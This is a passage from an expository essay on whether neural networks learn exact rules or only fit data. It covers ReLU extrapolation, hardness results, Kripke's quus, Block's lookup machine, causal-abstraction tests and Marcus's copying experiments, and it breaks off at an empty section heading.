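The networks did much better when the target was linear, like addition. In the idealised setting, Xu and colleagues proved that a network with two inputs needs only four well-chosen examples to learn such a target exactly. For addition, these could be 1 + 0, 0 + 1, −1 + 0 and 0 + (−1), after which the network adds every pair of real numbers correctly. A more practical condition is many examples in all directions from the origin. Errors were much larger when the training data left out some directions, for instance by keeping one input positive.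 The one-unit adder trained only on doubles had a similar problem, since all its examples lay in one direction.

Networks with other activations fail differently. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the output of a one-input network with sigmoid or tanh units (tanh is a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1) approaches a constant far from its training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. Their sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, a smoothed ReLU that is common in language models, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

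All these results are about networks that receive numbers as quantities. A language model receives numbers as strings of digits, so inputs outside its training region are usually longer sequences or contain unfamiliar symbols, and these cases need separate experiments.

### Two functions that agree on the training data

Another problem is that the training data may not determine the rule. Take sin x and the first five terms of its Taylor series:

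x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

The sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and almost 800 at 3π.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network with five hidden layers on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 156% of the average size of the right answer, which is worse than answering 0 every time. When they trained it on the polynomial instead, its error was 154% measured against the sine and 100.5% measured against the polynomial. So the network followed neither function there, whichever one it was trained on.

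The error on the sine fell to 0.3% when the inputs were sin x and cos x instead of x, although the error on the training range didn't change. The improvement is only modestly impressive because sin x is itself the answer, but it shows how much depends on choices made before training. A pretrained forecasting model called TimesFM already had a bias toward waves. It continued the data as a wave, with an error of about 9% relative to the sine, even when the data came from the polynomial.

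In that experiment the data had no noise, so a perfect observer could in principle have told the two functions apart. With noise it becomes much harder. Suppose we have n measurements with random errors of typical size σ, and the two functions differ by ε on the training range (the root of the average squared difference). Aguilar and colleagues proved that no method for choosing between them can guarantee a probability of being right greater than

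Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This includes testing on held-out data from the same range.

For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.00145 if the measurements are spread evenly. With σ = 0.1, a thousand measurements give at most a 59% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A 95% chance requires over 50,000 measurements. But a single measurement at 2π would be enough to tell the functions apart, since they differ by 12 there. Collecting data in a new place is often more useful than collecting more in the same place.

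If nobody can get such data, we need another way to choose among the functions that fit the data we have. Dakhmouche and Gorji propose a form of Occam's razor: preferring functions that satisfy simpler differential equations. They also tried a network that combines parts of different depths, to give it more varied building blocks. This cut the extrapolation error on the sine from 1.17 to 0.08, but raised it on the tanh function from 0.0018 to 0.0076. Preferring certain continuations helps when the target function fits the preference, but can otherwise increase the error.

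### When training can't find the weights

Even if the data determine the rule, training may not find it. Suppose the one-unit adder's weights start at −0.9 and −0.1 and all the examples are positive. The output is then 0 for every example, and it stays 0 when either weight changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, even though weights of 1 and 1 would give the correct sum for every example.

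Restarting training with different weights fixes some failures to learn a rule, but hardness results are about problems that no method can solve efficiently. In one of these problems, each example is a string of bits labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. So data can follow a simple rule that no efficient method can discover. Cryptography depends on functions of roughly this kind, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to work out from examples.

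van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, used Hirahara's result to argue that machine learning can't produce human-like intelligence in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't dispute that a suitable program exists. Their claim is that finding one is NP-hard, and they conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

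The proof assumes that some method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem and applies that method to the labelled strings instead of human behaviour. If a short program predicts the labels, the method should return a program that beats guessing, which we can check on fresh examples. If no such program exists, nothing the method returns will pass the check. So the method would also solve Hirahara's problem, which is intractable.

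In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on any data that a fast program can generate. The same argument would show that no machine can learn to classify ordinary photographs, which networks have done well since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

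I think this objection succeeds, because a class of problems can be hard as a whole and still contain many easy cases. Van Rooij and Guest still stood by their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long procedures. If the data include the written steps, the rule may be much easier to learn. He claims only that the proof fails to show that human behaviour is unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

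The hardness result rules out a method that efficiently learns every simple rule from examples, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Universal approximation therefore doesn't guarantee universal learning. But a particular rule may still be learnable, and four examples can be enough to learn addition.

### Rules that networks compute exactly

The pessimistic inference, from approximation to having no rule, overlooks networks that are exact. The one-unit adder is already exact for non-negative numbers, and a second unit extends it to negative ones. For every real number x,

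x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x is positive, the second term is 0. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second restores the sign. Replacing x with a + b gives a two-unit network that adds any two real numbers exactly, however large they are.

Networks can also compute logical rules. XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network computes it as

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

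The result is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1.

Another exact network for XOR is ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). Each of its units detects one of the two cases where the answer is 1, so the network is a small lookup table. The two networks agree on all bit inputs, so they represent XOR equally well. A lookup network like this can be built for any finite set of inputs, because a network can have a separate detector for each input.

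The table can be much larger than the formula, though. For example, one rule gives 1 if an odd number of 20 bits are 1. A table for this rule needs a detector for each of the 524,288 strings where the answer is 1, while a formula that adds up the bits and then zigzags between 0 and 1 as the total rises needs only 20 units. A limit on size can therefore rule out a table that a theorem about representation allows.

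### Inputs of any length

Some rules apply to inputs of any length, and no finite table can cover them all. Column addition is one. Let s be the sum of the two digits in a column and the carry from the column before, so s is a whole number from 0 to 19. Then

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

digit = ReLU(s) − 10·ReLU(s − 9) + 10·ReLU(s − 10).

For 47 + 38, the right-hand column has s = 15. The carry is 6 − 5 = 1 and the digit is 15 − 60 + 50 = 5. The next column has s = 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives a carry of 0 and a digit of 8, so the answer is 85. Three units can add whole numbers of any length by repeating this from right to left. Something outside the network has to supply the digits in order and keep the results, but the network never handles a number above 19.

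Addition is an easy case because you only have to remember the carry between columns. Many other procedures need more memory as the input gets longer. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can run any computer program, however much memory the program needs. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that networks fed their own output can be Turing-complete, and Jorge Pérez and colleagues later proved something similar for transformers.

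Siegelmann and Sontag's trick is to keep the memory in the digits of a single number s between 0 and 1, written in base 4. The digit 1 stands for a stored 0, and the digit 3 for a stored 1. To store a new bit b, the network replaces s with (s + 2b + 1)/4, which pushes the older digits one place to the right. To read the latest bit, it computes

ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3),

which is 1 if the first digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1. Multiplying s by 4 and subtracting that digit removes it again. Two numbers of this kind can do the work of the unlimited tape in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

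This goes beyond universal approximation, because one fixed network handles inputs of every length. But it relies on unlimited time and exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, and each stored bit takes up two of them, so the number can hold only about twelve bits of memory. Van Rooij and colleagues reasonably call such networks "highly idealised". A network that writes its intermediate results elsewhere avoids the precision problem but needs unlimited storage.

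Turing completeness is also a claim about which weights exist. Rocha and colleagues make this point about the Neural Turing Machine, a network that searches a separate memory by similarity. It can in principle run any program, but it learns how to search from its training data, so the search may not have a reliable target when an item is unfamiliar.

### Exactness as a criterion

Rocha and colleagues base a general test on the difference between fitting and exact computation. Under this test, a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the mechanism it uses to answer is "structurally equivalent" to the one that generated the data. The parts and operations of the two mechanisms must correspond, so that they agree on every allowed input, not just the kind the system was trained on.

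A ReLU network trained on |x|, the size of x without its sign, extrapolates almost perfectly, while one trained on x² soon goes wrong outside the training range. This is because |x| consists of two straight lines, which ReLU units can represent exactly, whereas x² is curved. To extrapolate correctly, the network also needs training data that cover every bend in the function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if its training data cover only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

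The criterion concerns how a system answers, not how it learns. Differentiable ILP, for instance, uses gradient descent to search for a logical program, then discards the network and runs the program. After training on whole numbers from 0 to 6, its program worked on test numbers of any size.

The hardest question is where the exact rule comes from. Rocha and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted 1,200 values of sin(x² + y²). The search found the right formula, while a group of neural networks made errors of more than 4 outside the training region, though the function's values lie between −1 and 1. But the researchers had included sine among the operations the search could use, and when they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula. They acknowledge this dependence and argue that most of the exactness in current systems comes from the people who designed them.

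They also say that the criterion "is not a theorem", and they list findings that would refute it, such as a fitted network that matches a curved target exactly, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. No finite test could fully establish such a match. A more practical refutation would be evidence that extrapolation to a target the network can't represent exactly keeps improving with more data or parameters, at a rate that doesn't approach zero.

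I find the criterion useful as a guide to where networks will fail, but too strict as a condition for generalising. Suppose training leaves the one-unit adder with weights of 1.001 and 0.999. Its error is then 0.001 × (a − b), so after rounding it gives the right sum for any two non-negative whole numbers less than 500 apart. Even if it had trained only on two-digit sums, it would be right about 1,000,000 + 1,000,100. It would therefore generalise far beyond its training data without being exact, although it would still get some sums wrong, such as 1,000 + 0, for which it gives 1,001.

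Rocha and colleagues could fairly answer that rounding only hides the error, and that the error matters when a system uses its own answers in further calculations. But if "generalises" means being exactly right on every input, the criterion is close to true by definition. It would also exclude their own success with |x|, because a trained network's slopes are rarely exactly 1 and −1. A slope of 1.001 gives an error of 1 at x = 1,000.

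### The argument that intelligence has no fixed rule

Landgrebe and Smith draw a much stronger conclusion, that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They point out that the universal approximation theorem covers only bounded regions and fixed target functions. In their view, human behaviour and its environment keep changing in ways that leave no fixed function to approximate.

They call this *non-ergodic*. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run matches the average over many separate runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so almost every gambler loses about 5% a round in the long run, and someone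 who watched only one gambler go broke would badly misjudge the average.

But the gamble follows a simple rule, and anyone who works out the two multipliers and their probabilities can calculate both averages. So a non-ergodic process can be learned, and the argument also depends on the claim that human intelligence has no stable rule of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, and they rely on their book for the argument that complex systems can't be modelled adequately.

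Their objection has some force for tasks where the right answer changes over time, such as judging what a remark means in a conversation. It has no force for addition, because 47 + 38 will still be 85 even if people start asking about larger numbers.

They are right that the theorem doesn't refute their thesis, since it guarantees nothing about unbounded or changing targets. But they also claim that it helps show "why intelligence cannot be modelled", because complex systems fall outside its scope. That doesn't follow, because whole numbers of unlimited length also fall outside its scope, and three ReLU units can add them by working on one column of digits at a time.

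## What does it mean to follow one rule rather than another?

The three ReLU units that add column by column follow that rule because someone chose their weights with it in mind. Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network, so it is less clear what would make column addition the rule it follows, rather than some other rule that gives the same answers.

Philosophers have asked the same question about people. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The two grammars allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences, so the boys all sound alike. Every boy's speech *fits* both grammars, because both describe it correctly, but only the grammar he learned *guides* his speech, because it is a cause of what he says. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.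 Native speakers who never studied grammar fit both grammars as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, but neither grammar guides them.

By this standard the three-unit adder isn't guided by column addition either, since it can't state anything. The linguist Noam Chomsky defended a middle position that suits networks better. He held that native speakers have one particular system of rules in mind, though they can't say what it is. Quine didn't rule this out, but he wanted to know what evidence could support it. Suppose one grammar splits a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another splits it into A and BC. Both accept the sentence, so we can't decide between them by asking people whether it is good English. Asking people which split is real doesn't help either, because nobody has said what makes a split real. Quine thought that people's willingness to make certain transformations or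 inferences might favour one grammar. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that the general consensus is that Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms, but King disagrees.

### Quus

Quine's two grammars agree on every sentence. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke considered two rules that agree only on the cases that have come up so far. He defined a function called "quus":

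x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the argument. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she has always used "plus" to mean quus, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so to be consistent she should answer 5.

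Her past answers can't refute the sceptic, because plus and quus agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 problems with both numbers between 0 and 56. Asking a calculator for 68 + 57 would show whether it computes this particular quus, but the sceptic can then raise the threshold above the largest number anyone has tested, so there is always another rule that fits every answer so far.

The sceptic allows the person perfect access to every fact about their own mind and past behaviour, and asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant addition rather than quus. Addition is simpler than quus, which is a good reason to bet that the person meant addition, but it doesn't make it true that they did. A general instruction in the person's head doesn't make it true either, because its words are open to the same doubt as "plus". If the instruction is to count two heaps together, perhaps "count" has always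 meant something that differs from ordinary counting for heaps of 57 or more.

A more promising answer is that she is disposed to give the sum when asked. But some numbers are too long for any human brain to process, so her dispositions don't cover every sum either. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers.

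Errors are another problem for the view that a person's dispositions determine which rule they follow. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function he is disposed to compute, then he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. To call it a mistake, we need a standard other than what Smith is disposed to answer.

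### Why opening the machine doesn't settle it

*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016), which draws mostly on a lecture that Kripke gave in 1984, explains his argument that looking inside a machine isn't enough to find out which function it computes. Every physical calculator occasionally makes mistakes and eventually breaks down, so its actual outputs never match multiplication for all numbers. To say that it multiplies, we have to treat its mistakes as malfunctions. But a malfunction is a failure to do what the machine is for, and what it is for isn't a physical property of its gears or circuits. Whether an event counts as a malfunction or normal operation can depend on which program the machine is running.

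Suppose a network answers 28 to 19 + 19, and engineers find that the connection from the units column to the tens column has a weight of zero. This explains the 28, but the zero could be a defect in an adder or a working part of a machine for adding without carrying, and the network is physically the same in both cases.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the usual definition of physical computation already escapes Kripke's criticism without circular reasoning. In practice, the difficulty is also smaller for a network that engineers trained to add. They chose addition as the target function, so 28 is wrong by their standard. Their choice doesn't show what procedure the network uses, but researchers can help settle that by inspecting the network. If it computes quus, something inside it must respond to whether a number has reached 57.

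### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a system could respond sensibly to anything anyone said to it and still not be intelligent. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

Block imagined programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. It would never give a foolish reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is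 intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, though the process needn't be like ours. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information differently.

A common reply is that nobody could build Block's memorising machine. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, that allows 10^1500 different hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) uses this kind of reasoning to defend the Turing test, arguing that no memorising machine can pass it. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

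These positions are compatible. If no real machine could hold the table, then a long, sensible conversation is good evidence that the system is doing something other than looking up replies. But this inference depends on how much the machine can store, which is a fact about its insides. The inference fails for two-digit addition, because a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 fits easily on a cheap chip.

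A different objection, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The objection would preserve the behaviourist view, but it gives up the assumption that the machine talks just as an intelligent person would.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists deal with errors like Smith's using Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who knows the right form but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". In tests of AI, competence usually means the general ability that a test is supposed to measure, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) define it in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence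 in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

Firestone points out that a person and a machine can get the same score for different reasons, or different scores despite having similar knowledge. He suggests removing whatever might be limiting performance and testing again. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support, so their clumsiness had apparently hidden what they knew. This approach can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language, in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking, but he never learned its grammar.

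Smith can take a test of this kind too. If he gets 38 when he has pencil and paper, his trouble was probably keeping the carry in mind. If he still writes 28, poor memory is no longer a good explanation. With this test, the claim "he knows the rule but slipped" can turn out false, so it can't excuse every wrong answer. The test doesn't fully answer Kripke, because we still have to decide what counts as helping Smith and what counts as giving him a different procedure.

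### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits the task. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The *implementation* level covers what physical parts carry out those steps.

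A shop's cash register computes addition because the total bill should be the sum of the prices. It might add the decimal digits from right to left, carrying when needed. Burgess mentions that a mechanical adder can carry a one by turning a gear and an electronic adder by sending a pulse, so the same algorithm can have different implementations. A list of all a neural network's weights and activations is close to an implementation-level description, so someone could have the whole list and still not know whether the network carries when it adds.

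The levels help separate the puzzles above. Plus and quus are different functions, so they differ at the computational level. Quine's schoolboys produce the same sentences with different grammars, so they differ only at the algorithmic level. We need evidence about both levels to find out whether a network follows the rule for column addition.

### Four tests for a network that adds

The weakest test of a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 is whether its outputs are right on usual inputs, the kind of problems it trained on. A network with a perfect score may still make errors. One that gets one problem in a hundred wrong has a 37% chance of answering 100 randomly chosen problems correctly. In 3,025 of the 10,000 possible problems, no column adds up to more than 9. If the usual problems are all of this kind, a network that never carries will also get a perfect score.

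A stronger test checks outputs across the rule's whole domain. For this network that means all 10,000 problems, which a computer can run in moments. The test catches the network that never carries and Kripke's quus, which is wrong on 6,751 of the problems. It doesn't catch a lookup table or a version of quus with its threshold at 100.

If the domain is whole numbers of any length, nobody can test a network on every problem, so only a proof can show that it is always right, and that proof has to use the network's mechanism. For the three-unit column adder, checking the 20 possible column totals from 0 to 19 is enough, because the same three units handle every column.

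Another test is to change the input and check whether the output changes as the rule requires. Going from 42 + 37 to 42 + 38 should change the answer from 79 to 80, but a network that never carries goes from 79 to 70. If the inputs are only pairs of numbers, a network that has already answered all 10,000 problems correctly passes automatically. The test is harder to pass when the input also contains details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the names in a word problem. A table that stores exact wordings then fails if apples are changed to pears and the new wording isn't in the table. A big enough table would still pass, as Block's machine shows, because every test so far checks only behaviour.

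The strongest test is to look for internal variables that match the steps of the rule and then alter them. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks in 2021 under the name *causal abstraction*. In column addition, one such variable is the carry from the ones column. Suppose researchers think a certain group of hidden units holds it. They run the network on 47 + 38, where the carry is 1, and record those units' values. Then they run it on 42 + 35, where the carry is 0, but replace those units' values with the recorded ones.

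If the units hold the carry, the network should now calculate 2 + 5 = 7 and 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and output 87. Neither problem has that answer, so the network can't have got it by switching from one to the other. Values recorded from 16 + 27, which also carries a 1, should give 87 as well. Putting the carry from 42 + 35 into 47 + 38 should give 75. A plain lookup table has no part that represents the carry. If the researchers made it read the entry for 47 + 38 instead of the one for 42 + 35, it would output 85.

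Researchers could make almost any network appear to carry in this test by choosing different units for each problem. Burgess mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that any physical system fits any computational description if we are free to choose how to interpret its states. To avoid this problem, researchers should choose the units in advance, keep the interpretation simple, and try it on new problems. A network that fails the test may still follow a rule. For example, a network that adds by counting up has no carry from the ones column to find, so it would need a test based on the steps of counting.

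### Who would accept which test

Someone who only needs correct two-digit sums can stop testing the network once it has got all of them right. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, went further and held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we would be as justified in attributing implicit knowledge of that language to it as to a person, whatever its mechanism. On that view, broad enough tests of behaviour are sufficient grounds for attributing knowledge.

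Quine would also accept them as showing that the network fits the rule. But he would want some further observable difference before saying that it follows one rule rather than another with the same outputs. Altering the carry provides one, though not the sort of behaviour he had in mind, and the network doesn't have to be able to state the rule. Block wouldn't accept any behavioural test as enough for intelligence. But his Martian example suggests that he wouldn't insist on column addition either, since other procedures could be just as good.

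In Communications of the ACM, Saba describes two agents that can both answer 21 to 3 * (5 + 2), but he says only the one with a model of arithmetic understands what it is doing. So he doesn't consider two computations the same just because their outputs match. He also wants a system to handle every pair of numbers and explain its answers, so he wouldn't be satisfied even if researchers succeeded in altering the carry in a network's two-digit sums. That success would still count against his claim that networks can't work with variables at all, because the carry would be a variable the network had learned to use.

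In a second Communications of the ACM article, Saba argues that no system can learn universal truths from data, because learning with zero error takes infinitely many examples. That is too strong as a general claim, because the idealised networks that Xu and colleagues studied learned addition exactly from only four examples.

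## Can a trained network extend a rule to inputs unlike its examples?

The idealised networks that learned addition from four examples received each number as a single quantity. Many networks instead receive words or digits as separate symbols, and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what such networks can learn. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that produced the past tense of English verbs without containing anything like the rule "add -ed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that it generalised wrongly, giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail". A child who has the rule can apply it to any regular verb, even an invented one like "wug".

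English verbs make a messy test because so many are irregular. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus used a rule without exceptions, which was to copy the input.

### A network that copies 1111 as 1110

Marcus gave people four inputs, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with an identical output, and asked what goes with 1111. They said 1111. He then trained a network to copy four-digit binary numbers that all ended in 0. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a few hidden units in between. When he tested it on 1111, it generally returned 1110.

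The failure follows from the way gradient descent changes weights. To keep the algebra short, leave out the hidden units and let each output be a weighted sum of the inputs:

y_j = w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + w_j3·x₃ + w_j4·x₄

If t_j is the correct value of output j and η is a small step size, one training example changes each weight by

−η·(y_j − t_j)·x_i.

The fourth input, x₄, is 0 in every example, so this product is always 0 for the weights on the connections from x₄. Those weights keep their small random starting values however long training lasts.

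The weights into the fourth output change only in response to that output's own error, y₄ − t₄. The correct value t₄ is 0 in every training example, so training reduces the influence of the first three inputs on this output to zero. The other three outputs learn to copy their inputs, but this doesn't affect the fourth. When the input is 1111, the fourth output equals the untrained weight w₄₄, which rounds to 0 if it is below ½. The other outputs are close to 1, so in that case the answer is 1110.

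Adding hidden units doesn't solve the problem. The weights from the fourth input to the hidden units still never change, and the weights from the hidden units to the fourth output still change only in response to that output's error.

Marcus tested whether the network had failed only because it lacked practice with the fourth digit. He used a network with an extra input unit that signaled whether to copy a number or invert it by turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all 16 numbers, but to copy only those ending in 0. It still couldn't copy 1111, although the fourth digit had been 1 in half the inversion examples.

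Marcus accepts that some networks can follow rules. If a single unit carries a whole number as its activation, one connection with a weight of 1 copies every number, and training only has to find that weight. A network with a unit for each digit can also represent copying, and Marcus says that such a network implements an algebraic rule. But it can represent many other mappings too, so what it learns depends on how its designers encode the input and train it. He argues that networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by the usual methods can't extend a one-to-one rule like copying from some units to others.

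He also accepted that 1110 is a reasonable inference from data in which the last digit is never 1, and that people sometimes generalise just as narrowly. In one experiment he cites, people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while researchers secretly distorted the feedback at one or two places. People adjusted their aim at those places, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance from them.

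### Elman's reply and the word "blicket"

Marcus made a similar argument about language. He used a type of network designed by Jeff Elman, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next. He gave it a separate unit for each word and trained it on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", but it failed to complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Elman replied in 1998, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, that a network should not be expected to respond sensibly through a unit it has never used. He compared the network to cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, which don't develop the neurons that respond to them. Babies in experiments hear new words, but those words are made of familiar sounds.

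Elman thought the more important question was whether a network can use a familiar word in a new role. He trained one on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never a direct object. After 5,000 training steps, it still assigned "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" there along with other words for people. "Boy" had appeared as the subject of many of the same verbs as "girl" and "Bob", so the network had learned to represent the three words similarly.

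Marcus answered that this was a different task, because many words can follow "talks to" and the network had already seen "boy" elsewhere. Elman's simulation shows that networks can go beyond the exact combinations in their training data. But his comparison with cats doesn't explain why Marcus's other network couldn't copy 1111 after being trained to invert all 16 numbers, since that training included plenty of examples involving the fourth digit.

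Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, questioned the comparison between networks and people. Someone who reads "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and the same pattern with "frog" can complete one that starts with "blicket" within seconds. Hadley argued that synapses don't change fast enough for this to be training on the examples, so people must be using skills they already have. A network with random starting weights has no such skills. He thought a fairer test was whether a network can combine what it learned earlier to pick up a new pattern this quickly, and he doubted it could without symbols and rules inside it.

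### A proof about YY and YZ

Marcus's argument became a general theorem in Tupper and Shahriari's *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016). In an example language, a two-letter word is valid if both letters are the same. A learner sees valid words like AA and CC and invalid words like GA and EH, but none containing Y or Z. People would presumably accept YY and reject YZ.

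Let L(D, w) be the score that a learning algorithm gives to a word w after training on data D. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z whenever either is the second letter. It turns YY into YZ, but leaves D unchanged because no training word contains these letters. Suppose the algorithm treats Y and Z alike, so that applying τ to both the training data and the test word doesn't change the score. Then

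L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The algorithm therefore can't accept YY and reject YZ.

An ordinary network treats Y and Z alike on average if each letter has its own input unit. The two units' starting weights are random draws from the same distribution, so the units don't differ systematically before training. A single network may score YY higher than YZ by luck, but the average scores over many networks are equal. Extra layers don't help, and neither do extra examples unless some have Y or Z as the second letter.

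Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, extended the proof to common forms of gradient descent and tested different encodings. They trained networks on the 24 valid words from AA to XX and 48 invalid ones, repeating this 40 times for each design. With one unit per letter, the networks couldn't distinguish YY from YZ. When the researchers instead encoded each letter as a random pattern with 3 of 26 units switched on, networks with up to three hidden layers gave YY and ZZ higher average scores than YZ and ZY, though the distinction was only partial.

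The patterns probably helped because other letters had used some of the same units as Y, so Y was no longer entirely new. But Tupper and Shahriari had also tried encoding each letter as a pattern over several units, with a different training method, and their networks scored YY and YZ equally high. An encoding with shared units allows a network to generalise to new letters but doesn't guarantee it.

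### Convolution and shared weights

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, avoid the problem with 1111. They use the same weights at every position. In a simple version of the copying task, each output would be

y_i = u·x_(i−1) + v·x_i + w·x_(i+1),

with the same u, v and w for every digit. Copying the earlier digits teaches the network that v should be 1 and the other two weights 0. The last position uses these weights as well, so the network copies a 1 there even if it has only ever seen a 0.

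Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested this with five-digit binary numbers. They trained networks on the 16 even numbers, tested them on the 16 odd ones, and averaged the results over 100 runs. A convolutional network got 100% of the odd numbers right, while an ordinary network, with a separate weight for each connection, got 12%. The ordinary network's few successes presumably came from runs in which the untrained weight for the last digit happened to start high enough.

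The result shows that a neural network can make this generalisation, but the convolutional network succeeded because its designers had made it treat all positions alike. It can't represent "copy the first four digits and always end in 0", except perhaps through special treatment at the edges, so training could produce fewer wrong functions.

People seem to need something like this constraint too. Mitchell and Bowers point out that we could replace the digits with arbitrary symbols that differ from place to place and shuffle their order in the output. The task would be no harder for the ordinary network, because it has no information about which positions correspond, but people would no longer find the rule obvious.

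Sharing weights helps only if it links what is new to what the network has already learned. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, use the same weights for the first and second letters of a word. Brugiapaglia and her colleagues proved that such networks still can't tell YY from YZ when each letter has its own unit, because Y is new in both positions. Mitchell and Bowers therefore applied convolution differently for a second task, sharing weights across words. The network had to distinguish patterns like "ga ti ga" from patterns like "ga ti ti" and then do the same with new words. Marcus and his colleagues had found in 1999 that seven-month-old babies can tell such patterns apart after two minutes of listening, and Mitchell and Bowers's network could do it too.

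### Learning to jump twice

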